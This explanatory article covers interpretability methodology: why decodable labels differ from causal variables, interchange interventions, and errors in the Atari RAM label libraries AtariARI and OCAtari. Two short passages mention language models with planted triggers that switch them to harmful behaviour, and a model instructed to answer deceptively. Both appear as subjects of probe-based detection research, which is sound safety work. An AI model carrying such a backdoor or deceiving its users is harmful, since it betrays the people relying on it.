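# When human labels for a system's state differ from the variables the system computes with

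## What a label claims, and how an intervention tests it

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies the inside of a trained system to find out what it has learned and why it produces one output and not another. A neural network's state is a long list of numbers, called activations, that it computes from the input on the way to the output. Engineers design the training procedure but don't decide in advance what any of these numbers will stand for, so researchers try to work that out afterwards. An attribution method scores each input or internal part by how much it contributed to an output. A sparse autoencoder is a second network, trained to rewrite the first one's activations as a few active features out of many. Circuit discovery is the search for the small set of components and connections (the circuit) that carries out one task.

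All of these methods return a result on any network, and the result often looks sensible, but it is harder to establish whether it is true. Maier, Bayer and Krauss (2026), in *A Differentiable Atari VCS*, describe the difficulty as a choice between two bad options. People fully understand decision trees and rule lists, but the explanation of such a system is more or less the system itself, so explaining them doesn't test a method. Deep networks do need explaining, but nobody has an independent account of them to check the explanation against. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, list some consequences: researchers score each family of methods on its own metric, sometimes on hand-picked examples, and they can credit an explanation for being persuasive when they should require it to match the mechanism.

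Benchmarks deal with this by scoring every method against a set of labels that serves as an answer key. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) built *MIB*, a benchmark for methods that locate circuits and variables. For an ordinary language model, they can measure how well a proposed circuit reproduces the model's behaviour, but they don't know the best possible score. They also trained one network to contain a known circuit, so for that network they can check each connection a method picks out against the true circuit.

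Few systems come with a planted mechanism, so someone usually has to write down what the variables stand for. For Atari games, Anand, Racah and colleagues took names for memory locations from commented listings of the games' code and packaged them as software that labels every frame automatically (*Unsupervised State Representation Learning in Atari*, 2019). People who install such a library get the names without having to read the code.

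A label is a human-readable name, such as "player x-position", that a person or a library attaches to part of a system's state. Readers can easily take it to mean both that the labelled value tracks something an observer can see and that the system uses the value to produce its behaviour. The first claim can be true while the second is false, as a very small program can show.

### A program with two positions

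Suppose a game moves one object left and right. The program keeps two numbers in memory, *p* and *d*, and does three things in every frame:

1. It reads the joystick *j*, which is −1, 0 or +1, and sets *p* to *p* + *j*.
2. It sets *d* to *p* + 8.
3. It draws the object at column *d* of the screen.

The 8 might be the width of a border. Nothing else in the program reads *d*.

A researcher who has never seen the code wants to know where the program stores the object's position. The usual first tool is a probe, a small model trained to predict a label from a system's internal state. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) describes the standard set-up. The original network maps an input *x* to an output, producing a state *f*<sub>l</sub>(*x*) at layer *l*. The researcher freezes the network, collects pairs of states and labels, trains the probe on some of the pairs and measures its accuracy on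 the rest. If the probe predicts those labels accurately, the label is decodable from that state.

In the game, "column of the object on the screen" can be decoded perfectly from *d*, which equals it, or from *p*, by adding 8. If a probe takes both numbers as input, the formula *ap* + (1 − *a*)*d* + 8*a* always gives the right column, for any weight *a*. So the researcher can't tell from the probe's accuracy or its weights which number drives the game.

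Better controls do not help here. In one that Belinkov describes, researchers assign random labels and check that the probe does much worse on them, which guards against a probe that has only memorised its training examples. Both *p* and *d* would pass this control. Another experiment in the same review is more relevant. Researchers trained networks on data in which some property of the sentences had the same value in every example, so the property was useless for the task, yet a probe could still learn to predict it. Belinkov says early work took for granted that the network uses what the probe finds.

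To answer that, the researcher has to change something. An intervention sets part of the internal state to a chosen value and observes what follows. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, define it formally as replacing the rule that computes a variable with a constant, while every other rule stays as it was. Say *p* starts at 40 and the player holds the joystick to the right. In frame 1 the researcher either writes 100 to *p* (in place of step 1) or writes 108 to *d* (in place of step 2). The object then appears at these columns:

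| | Frame 1 | Frame 2 | Frame 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 49 | 50 | 51 |
| 100 written to *p* | 108 | 109 | 110 |
| 108 written to *d* | 108 | 50 | 51 |

Writing to *p* moves the object permanently, while writing to *d* changes only one picture before the program overwrites the value and the object appears where it would have been anyway. In this game, *p* is a causal variable, a quantity inside the system such that changing it alone predictably changes what the system does next. *d* is a display copy, a stored value that the program computes from a causal variable only for output.

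The two interventions look identical in frame 1, so someone who examined only that frame would correctly conclude that *d* is as causal as *p* for that frame. A claim that a system "uses" a value is therefore incomplete without the behaviour that the value affects. For a game, the interesting behaviour is usually what happens in later frames.

### Swapping values between runs

Writing 100 into memory raises a worry: perhaps the object never gets that far in real play, and the program does something odd when it does. The interchange intervention avoids arbitrary values. The researcher runs the system twice, on a base input and on a source input, and then repeats the base run with one part of the state replaced by its value from the source run. Every inserted value is thus one the system really produces, which is the advantage Mueller and colleagues cite for this kind of test. (The combination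 of values can still be one that no input would produce, and interventions have other ways to mislead.)

A hypothesis about the inserted part predicts what the output should become. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps for which the prediction comes true. In simplified notation, the definition from Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, is

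$$\mathrm{IIA}=\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(b,s)\in D}\mathbf{1}\big[\,N_{b\leftarrow s}=H_{b\leftarrow s}\,\big]$$

where *D* is a set of base and source pairs, *N* is the output of the real system on base run *b* after it receives the labelled part from source run *s*, and *H* is the output that the hypothesis predicts for the same swap. The bracket counts 1 when the two agree and 0 when they do not.

Three runs of the game are each paused at the end of a frame. In run A, *p* is 10 and the joystick is about to go right. In run B, *p* is 30 and the joystick will stay still. In run C, *p* is 50 and the joystick is about to go left. The hypothesis is that the labelled number holds the position the program uses to compute the next one, so the next column should be the source run's position, plus the base run's joystick movement, plus 8.

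| Base | Source | Predicted column | After swapping *p* | After swapping *d* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | 39 | 39 | 19 |
| A | C | 59 | 59 | 19 |
| B | A | 18 | 18 | 38 |
| B | C | 58 | 58 | 38 |
| C | A | 17 | 17 | 57 |
| C | B | 37 | 37 | 57 |

The label on *p* scores 6 out of 6 and the label on *d* scores 0, although a probe reads the position from *d* without error.

The score depends on how finely the researcher measures the output. Suppose the screen is 80 columns wide and the researcher records only whether the object is in the left half (columns 0 to 39) or the right half. The label on *d* now agrees with the prediction for A with B and for B with A, and scores 33%. Including each run paired with itself, as the full formula does, adds three trivial agreements and raises the score to 5 out of 9, or 56%. None of these agreements occurs because the system uses *d*. A middling accuracy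 therefore means little unless the researcher compares it with the score that an irrelevant part of the state would get on the same pairs.

High scores also need careful interpretation. Geiger and Wu's paper describes a toy network that computes "and", and its output is correct for all four possible pairs of inputs. It has two hidden units. The first is 0.45 times input one plus 0.05 times input two, the second is 0.05 times input one plus 0.5 times input two, and the output is true when their sum exceeds 1. The natural labels for the units are "input one" and "input two". Suppose we run the network on (true, false) but replace the second unit's value with its value from a run on (false, true). If the labels were right, the output would be true, because both units would now represent a true input. But the sum is 0.45 + 0.50 = 0.95, so the output is false. Each unit normally includes a small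 contribution from the other input, and the sum can't exceed 1 without those contributions. Of the 32 possible swaps, 6 produce a different output from the one the labels imply, which gives an accuracy of 81.25%.

### Four ways a label can diverge

In Geiger and Ibeling's theory, tying a name to a state requires choosing which low-level variables belong to the name and mapping their values to values of the named quantity. Either step can go wrong. Someone might attach "object position" to a neighbouring memory cell that holds the score. Or they might correctly pick *p* but forget to add 8, so that the label gives column 40 when the object is at column 48.

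The two mistakes need different tests. An interchange intervention exposes the wrong address, because swapping the score between runs will not move the object. It can miss the forgotten 8, because a swap copies the raw value without decoding it. To catch that decoding error, the researcher has to write a chosen value and see where the object lands. *PLOT* (2026), a paper on locating variables inside networks, draws the same distinction between a recipe for intervening and a map from the network's values to the named variable's values.

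**The label names a display copy or some other correlate.** This is the case of *d*, and trained networks contain things very like it. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, trained a vision transformer to count black shapes, from one to ten, until it made no errors. A vision transformer cuts an image into square patches and keeps a vector of activations for each patch, along with one summary vector that combines evidence for the answer. In the final layers, a probe can decode the total count from the vector of a single shape with more than 90% accuracy, but swapping that vector between images with different counts doesn't change the answer. In the middle layers, the probe does poorly on the same vectors, but swapping them changes the answer from 1 to 2 or from 2 to 1. A researcher who relied on the probe would have picked the wrong layers. The swaps covered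 20 image pairs in one trained network, so they don't establish how common the pattern is, but they show that information can be easy to decode without being used, or used without being easy to decode.

In language models the split looks less clean. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied Gemma-2-9B, a Google language model, after telling it to answer deceptively. They took a probe that detects from the model's activations whether a statement is true, and used a sparse autoencoder to break the probe's direction into features. They then deleted features in equal-sized groups. Deleting features that ranked high for both the probe and the model's own answer flipped the model's true-or-false answer on 13 to 27% of statements, depending on how many features they deleted. Deleting features that ranked high only for the probe flipped about 6% of answers, and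 deleting random features flipped 1%.

So the probe does rely on features that have a small but nonzero effect on the model. When Tiwari and colleagues chose the features on one half of the data and tested them on the other half, the gap narrowed to 12.2% against 8.5%. Unlike a display copy in a program, which has no effect after one frame, a network's correlates may have some influence of their own.

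**The label holds the right information in a form the system does not use.** Geiger and Ibeling give an example in which a label passes a probe but fails a swap. A system takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, stores them as a pair of numbers rotated by 20 degrees, and computes "and" from that pair. The first stored number is 0 for inputs (0, 0), about 0.34 for (0, 1), 0.94 for (1, 0) and 1.28 for (1, 1). The first input is 1 exactly when this number exceeds 0.6, so the label "first input" looks perfect.

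Now the researcher takes a base run with inputs (0, 1) and replaces its first stored number with the one from a run with inputs (1, 0). The label predicts an output of 1, because both inputs should now be 1. But the system un-rotates the pair, gets a total of about 1.77, and outputs 0, since it requires exactly 2. The prediction fails because the system uses the stored numbers together rather than one at a time, not because the state is missing anything. If the researcher turns the axes back by 20 degrees and swaps along those, the output is 1, as predicted. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) includes this rotation in its test, applying it before the swap and then counting agreements as before.

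**The system uses a variable nobody labelled.** Suppose the game has a third number, a speed *s*, and step 1 sets *p* to *p* + *sj*. The speed is normally 1 and becomes 2 when the object picks up a bonus. An answer key that lists only the position is then incomplete, and a method that correctly reports *s* as important will lose marks.

Interchange interventions may not reveal the gap, because the label on *p* still scores 100% if every test run has a speed of 1. Lin and Liu (2026) write in *Position* that "Validation is not identification", meaning that a successful test shows what changed under an intervention but does not by itself show that the proposed mechanism is the whole reason. In a game, someone can read the code and find *s*. But Mueller and colleagues warn that a language model's concepts may bear no relation to the ones a person would use for the same task, in which case people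 may have no name for what the label leaves out.

### Right for one question, wrong for another

A label on *d* can still be useful. Anand and colleagues wrote their Atari labels to evaluate encoders, networks that compress a screen image into a short vector. To test whether the vector retains things like the ball's position, they trained linear probes to predict each label from it. A display copy works as well as the original for this purpose, and may work better, since *d* matches the screen exactly and *p* is off by 8. But the same label is wrong as a claim about which variable the game computes with.

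Barez and colleagues consider probes suitable for showing that information is present, comparing layers, checking whether a network has encoded something sensitive and suggesting hypotheses to test. Probes do not support the claim that the network uses the information they find. One of the survey's examples concerns language models with a planted trigger, such as a mention of the year 2024, that switches them to harmful behaviour. A simple linear detector distinguished triggered inputs from normal ones with a score above 0.99, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Such a detector can work even if the network does not use the signal it reads, as long as that signal keeps tracking the one the network does use.

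Researchers do not always separate the two questions in their papers. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, distinguish claims that two things vary together, claims that changing one changes the other, and claims about what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different. They compare 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers with the evidence behind them. In roughly half, a reader could take the wording to assert more than the method had established, often because of verbs like "encodes". They attribute this to the unsettled vocabulary of a young field and do not think the findings are unreliable.

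## Atari memory labels: how they were made and where they fail

The Atari 2600, a home games console from 1977, has 128 bytes of working memory, each holding a whole number from 0 to 255. A programmer had to fit the position of everything that moves, plus the score, the timers and the remaining lives, into those 128 numbers. *The Arcade Learning Environment* (2012), the paper behind the software that many AI researchers use to run these games, points out that the memory holds information missing from a single picture. One frame of Pong doesn't show which way the ball is going, but the memory has to hold the complete state of the game, so it should be enough to work out what happens next.

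Nothing in the console records what the bytes of memory mean, and each game uses them differently. The player's horizontal position is in byte 41 in BeamRider but byte 16 in Assault, though both are shooting games. A program can learn without knowing what the bytes mean. The memory-based agent in *The Arcade Learning Environment* took all 1,024 bits as input, along with a signal for every pair of bits that were both 1. People need labels when they want to test what a program has learned, such as whether a network has learned where the ball is. That test requires the ball's true position in tens of thousands of frames, and reading it from memory takes far less work than marking it by hand on screenshots.

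Fans of the games make lists like this for their own purposes. Data Crystal's *Adventure (Atari 2600)/RAM map* lists the player's room, x and y at addresses 0A, 0B and 0C (10, 11 and 12 in decimal), followed by the dragons' rooms, positions and states. Each entry gives an address and a name, with no column for units or for how the address was identified.

### AtariARI

In March 2019, three months before his paper on Atari representations came out, Ankesh Anand asked on a forum for Atari enthusiasts whether anybody had documented the memory of each game (ankesh, 2019, *ram bits info for atari 2600 games*). For Montezuma's Revenge, he had found only that people "just played around and inspected the RAM". Another user, who admitted to knowing little about it, guessed that converting memory values to screen positions would take at least part of an emulator, a program that imitates the console.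 The guess was good, and most of the errors below come from skipping that step.

Anand and colleagues ended up using commented disassemblies. A disassembly turns the machine code on a cartridge back into readable instructions, and hobbyists add notes on what each instruction and memory address is for. The team found and verified variables for 22 games this way, but when describing the labelling they do not explain how they verified them. Their library, the Atari Annotated RAM Interface (AtariARI), has 308 labels, from 5 each for Pitfall, Q\*bert and River Raid to 41 for Asteroids. The largest group, 124 labels, gives the positions of enemies and other large objects. The rest cover the player's position, small objects such as balls and missiles, scores and lives, and miscellaneous items such as the blocks in Breakout.

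The paper defines a location label as an x or y coordinate on the screen. The software simply returns the byte.

Anand and colleagues built AtariARI to compare encoders by probing them. The encoders learn without labels. Each probe is a linear classifier, trained on 35,000 frames, that predicts which of the 256 possible values a byte has. Probes are scored by F1, which combines the share of a classifier's answers that are right with the share of cases it finds. A perfect score is 1. Averaged over the games, always guessing the most common value scores 0.14, an untrained network scores 0.44, and their own method, ST-DIM, scores 0.68. An encoder trained on the labels scores 0.82, which they treat as the best anyone could expect.

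The labels soon gained a reputation beyond that use. The software's instructions call them "ground truth". The Farama Foundation, which hosts the Arcade Learning Environment's documentation, tells users that the environment can't give them object positions and refers them to AtariARI. *Unsupervised Representation Learning in Partially Observable Atari Games* (Meng, 2023) used the labels and the probing procedure for 20 games and described the labels as state variables exposed from the source code. That is a fair description of where the addresses came from, but it makes it easy to overlook that the source code processes most of these numbers before they reach the screen.

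### OCAtari

Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues published OCAtari in 2023 as an improved and extended version of AtariARI. It returns a list of objects, each with a position, size and colour, instead of AtariARI's dictionary of bytes. Either of two extractors can produce the list. The vision extractor applies handwritten rules to the picture, using features such as object colour. The memory extractor reads bytes and calculates where the objects should be. By May 2024 the project listed 45 games, four of them still in progress. For Asteroids and BeamRider it offered only the vision extractor, although AtariARI has 41 labels for Asteroids.

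OCAtari had no complete set of disassemblies to work from, so it found many of the bytes by experiment. One method tracked an object on the screen and searched for bytes that correlated with its position. Another changed bytes to see what moved. OCAtari's documentation still lists the scripts, with names such as "Find Correlation", "Causative RAM" and "Alter RAM while playing".

Changing a byte and watching the game for more than one frame can show whether the byte is a variable or only its display copy (the next section describes a systematic version of this test). Some results of these experiments remain in code comments. In OCAtari's file for BeamRider, a comment on bytes 42 to 48 reads "no clue? kills player". The comment doesn't identify what the bytes represent, but unlike most labels, it records what happened to the game when someone changed them.

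### Numbers that need converting

The simplest failure is a missing offset. In BeamRider, OCAtari gets the ship's column by multiplying byte 41 by 1.5, dropping any fraction and subtracting 115. A byte value of 128 therefore means column 77, so using the raw byte as the column gives an error of 51 columns on a screen 160 columns wide.

AtariARI returns raw bytes, and some of them cannot be screen coordinates. The University of Stuttgart's notebook *Get RAM state of Montezuma's Revenge* prints AtariARI's labels for one moment of play. It shows the player at y = 235, a skull at 240 and another monster at 254, but the screen has only 210 rows. These may well be the right bytes to change if one wants to move the player, but they don't fit the definition of the label.

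Counts can be off in the same way. In Anand and colleagues' instructions, the example output for the opening of Ms. Pac-Man gives the number of lives as 3 in the emulator's count and 2 in the memory label. The game probably stores only the lives in reserve, excluding the one in play. OCAtari's file for Assault makes a similar adjustment, drawing one fewer life icon than the number in byte 101.

An offset is easy to correct once somebody notices it. Kangaroo's label for the player's height is harder to correct because the game stores the height as a category. Adding one to the category doesn't move the player by one row, so no single constant will turn it into a coordinate. The conversion has to map each category to a height.

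In BeamRider, a related case, enemies come down the screen along fixed beams that spread outwards from the centre. According to a comment in the code, an approaching enemy's position on the screen drifts outwards "while the RAM stays the same". The file also contains a commented-out attempt to correct for the drift with a linear formula, and a note that it didn't work because the drift is exponential. Next to it is a list of seven beams and their memory values, with the middle beam at 128.

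The byte that OCAtari labels as the enemy's x-position looks much more like the number of the beam the enemy is on. If so, the program's variable is fine and the error is in the label, which people chose by looking at the screen. A method that reported the beam number would describe the byte more accurately, but it would be marked wrong when scored against screen columns.

### Several quantities in one byte, or one quantity in several

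Programmers had so little memory that they often put more than one thing in a byte. Assault's byte 16, for example, is far from an ordinary coordinate. The console's video chip draws each line as the television's beam crosses the screen, rather than from a stored picture, so a program places an object by waiting for the right moment and then signalling the chip. Each pass of the usual waiting loop takes as long as the beam needs to cross 15 columns, which gives only a coarse position. A second number then shifts the object by up to 7 columns left or 8 right.

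In OCAtari's formula for Assault, the lower four bits of byte 16 select the coarse position and the upper four bits give the shift. As the cannon moves right one column at a time, the byte goes through these values:

| Column of the cannon | Value of byte 16 |
|---|---|
| 82 | 150 |
| 83 | 134 or 119 |
| 84 | 103 |
| 85 | 87 |

Two different values produce column 83 because the ranges of neighbouring coarse positions overlap by one column. Increasing the byte by 1, from 134 to 135, moves the cannon 15 columns to the right, while increasing it by 16 moves the cannon one column to the left. A researcher who wrote 100 into the byte to move the cannon to column 100 would see it at column 39.

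The address is still correct, and an interchange intervention on byte 16 could succeed every time because it would copy both halves of the byte together without decoding them.

Packing can also put several objects in one byte. OCAtari's documentation page *RAM extraction mode* explains that games like Space Invaders and Breakout use single bits to show or hide objects, usually with 1 for an object that is present. In Space Invaders the order of the bits is reversed. Breakout has 108 bricks but only 31 miscellaneous labels in AtariARI, so the labels can't correspond to individual bricks. If a byte covers eight bricks and one of them disappears, the value may fall by any power of two from 1 to 128, regardless of how much has changed in the game.

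Scores have the opposite problem. Assault spreads the score over bytes 0, 1 and 2, with two decimal digits in each. Each half of a byte holds one digit, which makes the digits easy to draw. But if the bytes are read as ordinary numbers, a score of 12,345 appears as 1, 35 and 69. When the score goes from 9,999 to 10,000, the three bytes change from 0, 153, 153 to 1, 0, 0, so two of them fall to zero even though the score has risen.

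AtariARI also splits the Montezuma's Revenge score into three labels, score_0, score_1 and score_2. In the Stuttgart notebook their values are 1, 8 and 0, which would make 10,800 if the game uses the same coding. Swapping only score_2 between runs would replace the last two digits and leave the rest unchanged, so the hypothesis that this byte holds the score would fail even though all three bytes are correctly located.

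River Raid combines two stored values in another way. OCAtari has to rebuild an object's position from an anchor and an offset, because neither is enough alone. AtariARI avoids this difficulty by having no labels for the ships, helicopters and fuel depots that fill the river. Its five labels for the game are one for the player's position, two for small objects and two for scores, lives or similar displays. A method that found the missing objects inside a network would therefore get no credit for it.

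### A meter that may be only a picture

Assault gives the player's cannon a temperature meter, which OCAtari labels "health" and reads from bytes 28 and 29. As the meter grows, byte 28 goes through 192, 224, 240, 248, 252, 254 and 255, and then byte 29 goes through 1, 3, 7, 15 and so on up to 255. Each step switches on one more bit, which adds four columns to the bar. In binary, byte 28 starts 11000000, 11100000, 11110000, filling from the highest bit down, while byte 29 fills from the lowest bit up.

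The video chip takes background graphics in this format, and the two bytes hold a drawing of the bar. The game may also read them to decide when the cannon overheats. It could equally store the temperature elsewhere and redraw the bar from it, which would make these bytes a display copy. Writing a half-full bar into the bytes and checking whether the cannon lasts longer would show which is true.

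### Labels with no byte behind them

Combat, the tank game that came with the console, stores no horizontal position for its tanks. The program only tells the video chip to shift a tank left or right, and the chip holds the result. The position plainly matters to what happens next, but no label on the 128 bytes can name it. It also means that the memory isn't quite the complete state of every game. (*The Arcade Learning Environment* notes another exception, cartridges that brought extra memory of their own.)

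OCAtari does something similar in Assault, though possibly only because nobody found the right byte. When the player fires sideways, the memory extractor uses byte 24 to detect the missile and byte 26 to get its direction. It calculates the missile's column rather than reading it from memory, starting from the cannon's position and adding or subtracting 8 each time it runs. It keeps the running total in its own variable. For an enemy missile, it similarly gets the column by storing the enemy's position when the shot appears.

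These labels can match the picture well during normal play, but they would fail under an intervention. Suppose a researcher pauses two runs while a missile is in flight and copies all 128 bytes of memory from one to the other. The game continues from the copied state, but the extractor keeps counting from its old total, so it reports a missile where there isn't one. A researcher who used that output as an answer key would wrongly attribute the discrepancy to the game or to the method under test.

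### Corrections in the repositories

Users of AtariARI have found errors too. Ecosyste.ms' *mila-iqia/atari-representation-learning issues and pull requests*, a copy of the project's issue list from February 2025, includes a report that the robots' x and y coordinates in Berzerk are mismatched. The report had been open for more than four years. This is consistent with the original paper, which counts 19 labels for the positions of enemies and other large objects in Berzerk, an odd number, so the labels can't all form x-y pairs.

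Another open report describes Seaquest's features as incorrect or ambiguous. A change that introduced more specific names for that game has been closed, as have changes to remove inconsistencies in Yar's Revenge and to make the label names in Private Eye consistent. One user complained in general terms that the x and y annotations were not aligned. Others asked for missing labels, such as those for the blue ghosts in Ms. Pac-Man and the direction of the ball in Pong. The game needs the ball's velocity to compute the next frame, but nobody can see that velocity in a single picture.

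Some comments in OCAtari's files contradict each other or the code. In the BeamRider file, two neighbouring comments label byte 83 differently, one as the number of torpedoes and the other as the number of enemies. A third labels byte 36 as the level, but the code reads bytes 33 to 39 as enemy positions. The file's heading describes it as the extractor for Kangaroo, so the comment about byte 36 is presumably left over from copying that game's file.

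The Assault file appears to contain an arithmetic error. The extractor calculates the row of the player's upward missile from byte 67, using one set of thresholds when byte 39, which holds the missile's column, is below 128 and another when it isn't. The two sets differ only in their first threshold, which is 25 in one and 23 in the other. As a result, when byte 67 is 23, the extractor reports the row as 50 or 59 depending on how the game encodes the column. This nine-row difference has no apparent basis in the game, so at least one of the values is probably wrong.

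Errors like these are hard to see from outside because the software returns a plausible number under a sensible name in every frame. A few people made the two libraries by annotating dozens of undocumented programs by hand, and the errors don't mean their work was careless by the standards of research software.

### What agreement with the screen measures

The OCAtari paper rates AtariARI's information as complete for 16 of the 22 games. Given OCAtari's purpose, "complete" presumably means roughly that the bytes are enough to recover the objects on the screen. This standard is useful, but labels can meet it without identifying the variables the program runs on. For example, the bytes for Assault's temperature meter would meet it whether or not the game ever reads them back.

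OCAtari's accuracy figures also measure agreement with the picture. OCAtari runs both extractors on the same frames and scores the memory extractor's objects against those the vision extractor finds, so a high score shows that the objects calculated from memory match the picture. The search for bytes had already used objects tracked on the screen, which means the picture was used both to help choose the bytes and to test that choice.

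Scores like this are also sensitive to things that have little to do with memory, such as an object's size. OCAtari's helper functions include one for intersection over union, the area that two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. The box for Assault's cannon is 8 columns by 8 rows, so if the calculated box is one column off, the shared area is 56 and the total is 72, which gives a score of 0.78. The same error gives a score of 0 for the upward missile, which is only one column wide, because the two boxes no longer overlap.

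The accuracy figure ranks two of the labels described above in the wrong order for anyone who wants a reference list of causal variables. The column for the sideways missile in Assault doesn't come from any byte in memory, yet it can score perfectly as long as the extractor's count matches the picture. The labels for BeamRider's enemies score badly because the number in memory stays the same while the picture shifts, but the game may use exactly that number.

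### Why AtariARI's labels mostly suit their original purpose

Several of these errors are harmless when the aim is to find out what an encoder retains. The classifier treats the 256 values of a byte as separate, unordered classes, so a missing offset only renames the classes, and an encoder that keeps the position scores the same either way. The same is true of Kangaroo's categories, decimal digits, and any other coding that gives each visible state its own value.

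The defence has limits. If two byte values produce the same picture, as 134 and 119 do in Assault, the classifier has to guess between them, so even a perfect encoder can't score perfectly. Assault isn't one of AtariARI's 22 games, but other games probably position objects this way too. Where a byte covers several bricks, the classifier has to get all of them right to predict its value. Some labels also describe objects that aren't there. In the Ms. Pac-Man example, the fruit's position is labelled 0, 0 before any fruit has appeared.

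Errors of this kind lower the scores of all encoders, including the one trained on the labels, so they may not distort comparisons much. The choice of which variables to label can distort them more. For Boxing, Anand and colleagues list seven labels: a clock, two scores, and the x and y coordinates of each boxer. ST-DIM averages 0.83 on the clock and scores, while an encoder trained to predict the pixels of the next frame averages 0.39. On the four position labels, the pixel predictor is slightly ahead, with 0.47 against 0.455. If AtariARI had left out the clock and scores, the pixel predictor would have ranked above ST-DIM on this game, even with every label correct.

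## Checking labels on a machine whose workings are fully known

Changing a byte and watching what the game does next is a much stronger test of a label than comparing the label with the screen. But people still have to name what changed, and they can choose a bad name. Two neuroscientists showed this on a simulated copy of the Atari's processor.

### A transistor for Donkey Kong

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, applied standard neuroscience methods to a chip that engineers already understand, the MOS 6502, which is virtually identical to the processor in the Atari 2600. Another team had photographed the silicon of several of these chips through a microscope and worked out how the 3,510 transistors connect. A transistor is an electrical switch, and a program can use the full wiring diagram to simulate the state of every one.

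Jonas and Kording ran Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall on the simulated chip. The simulation was too slow for real play and had no joystick, so they recorded ten seconds of each game starting up.

One of their experiments imitates a lesion study, in which a neuroscientist looks for behaviour that disappears when part of a brain is damaged. They jammed one transistor in the "on" position, started each game and checked whether it got as far as drawing its first frame. They did this for every transistor on the chip:

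| Result of jamming one transistor | Number of transistors |
|---|---|
| All three games fail | 1,560 |
| Two games fail | 200 |
| One game fails | 186 |
| No game fails | 1,565 |

(These counts add up to 3,511, so one of them must be off by one.)

The 186 transistors that each stop a single game belong to general-purpose circuits, such as one that adds two numbers, and have nothing to do with any game in particular. They are still tempting to name after games. If you jam one of them, Donkey Kong never appears and the other two games do. The result is the same every time because the simulation has no randomness. Jonas and Kording write that "perhaps there is a Donkey Kong transistor", and then call the finding grossly misleading.

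Damage to a general circuit can stop only one game. Suppose the jammed transistor prevents the adder from carrying a 1 from the lower four bits of a byte to the upper four. Before its first frame, game A computes 2 + 3, game B computes 10 + 4 and game C computes 9 + 8. Four bits can hold numbers up to 15, so A and B still get 5 and 14. C needs the carry and gets 1 instead of 17. If C uses the result to decide which instruction to run next, it crashes, and the transistor goes on the list as a "game C transistor".

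If the sum in C is changed to 9 + 6, the game starts normally, even with the transistor still jammed. If A is given the sum 12 + 12, it gets a wrong answer too. Someone who labelled the transistor "carry" would have predicted both results, but someone who labelled it "game C" would have predicted neither.

So the experiment shows an effect on only three programs, although the name implies something about what the transistor does in general. Jonas and Kording doubt that their findings would carry over to other games. They tried a fourth, Asteroids, but left it out because it didn't reliably produce a picture. Had it worked, they would probably have found that disabling some of the 186 transistors stopped it too. They think lesions would be far more informative if the experimenter could also control exactly which code the chip was running, as one does in the example by changing the sums.

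Labels from methods that only observed the chip were even easier to misread. For each transistor, Jonas and Kording counted how often it had switched on recently and compared that with the brightness of the latest pixel. A few transistors responded strongly to particular brightness levels, a kind of preference neuroscientists often use to describe brain cells. But the chip's design shows that none of the five transistors they present is directly involved in setting the brightness, and they suspect that the pattern reflects different stages of the game.

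They also used Granger causality, which tests whether the past of one signal improves predictions of another. They applied it to the average activity in five regions of the chip and compared the results with the real design. The analysis correctly showed that the instruction decoder affects the status bits and that the registers affect the accumulator, where the chip keeps the results of arithmetic. But it wrongly linked two independent parts of the decoder, and when the chip ran Pitfall, it missed the accumulator's influence on the registers. They could tell the correct links from the wrong ones only because they had the design.

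### An Atari console with gradients

Many methods for explaining neural networks rely on gradients, which measure how fast an output changes as each internal number changes slightly. The simulated 6502 has no useful gradients, because its transistors are either on or off. Maier and colleagues therefore rebuilt the whole console so software can compute gradients through it.

Maier and colleagues built their emulator twice, once in the programming language Julia and once in JAX, a numerical library for Python. They compared both versions with xitari, the emulator DeepMind released with its early Atari-playing networks. On all 64 games, both versions matched xitari in every byte of memory over 30 frames without input, and in every pixel over 60 frames with a fixed series of joystick actions. The console draws about 60 frames a second, so these comparisons cover at most a second of play and could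 have missed errors that appear only late in a game. They also compared the machine's state after each instruction, which makes errors in the common instructions unlikely.

The easiest part to explain is how the program reads memory. An emulator normally goes straight to the cell at address *a*. Maier and colleagues write the same operation as a sum over all cells:

$$\mathrm{read}(r,a)=\sum_i [\,i=a\,]\;r_i=r_a$$

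Here *r* is the list of memory cells, and the bracket is 1 for the requested address and 0 for every other, a pattern called one-hot. If four cells, numbered from zero, hold 7, 40, 3 and 12, then reading cell 1 gives 0×7 + 1×40 + 0×3 + 0×12 = 40, the same as an ordinary read. But this version also has a derivative with respect to each cell, which is 1 for cell 1 and 0 for the others. Software can follow these derivatives backwards through many reads to trace which bytes of memory, or of the cartridge, contributed to a pixel.

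Decisions are harder. A branch instruction either skips ahead by some distance δ or doesn't, so there is no gradual change for a derivative to measure. Maier and colleagues compute a blurred version alongside the real one. They set *z* to +1 if the program should jump and −1 if it shouldn't, and calculate a "soft" jump of *g*δ, where *g* = 1/(1 + e<sup>−α*z*</sup>) and α controls how sharp the decision is. Then they combine the two:

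$$\text{jump}=\text{soft}+\mathrm{stop}(\text{hard}-\text{soft})$$

The software treats whatever is inside the stop function as a constant when taking derivatives. The soft values cancel, so the program always makes the exact jump, but the derivative comes from the soft version. For a jump of 10 instruction bytes with α = 2, the soft jump is 8.8, but the program moves by 10. The derivative with respect to *z* is α*g*(1 − *g*)δ, about 2.1. With α = 6, the program still moves by 10, but the derivative drops to 0.15.

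Maier and colleagues prove that the forward run is exact at any setting, and they call the gradients "surrogate" because these are not derivatives of the real machine. In the example, the researcher chose α, and raising it from 2 to 6 made the derivative 14 times smaller without changing what the game did. Attribution based on these gradients could therefore rank a byte that acts through a branch above one that acts through ordinary arithmetic at one setting and below it at the other.

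The program can also run without the correction, using the soft values rounded to whole numbers. At α = 5, the longest jump in the Space Invaders run, 122 bytes, comes out 0.8 short and rounds to the wrong place. Maier and colleagues found that the game left its correct path at instruction 1,216. At α = 6, the same jump is only 0.3 short and rounds correctly.

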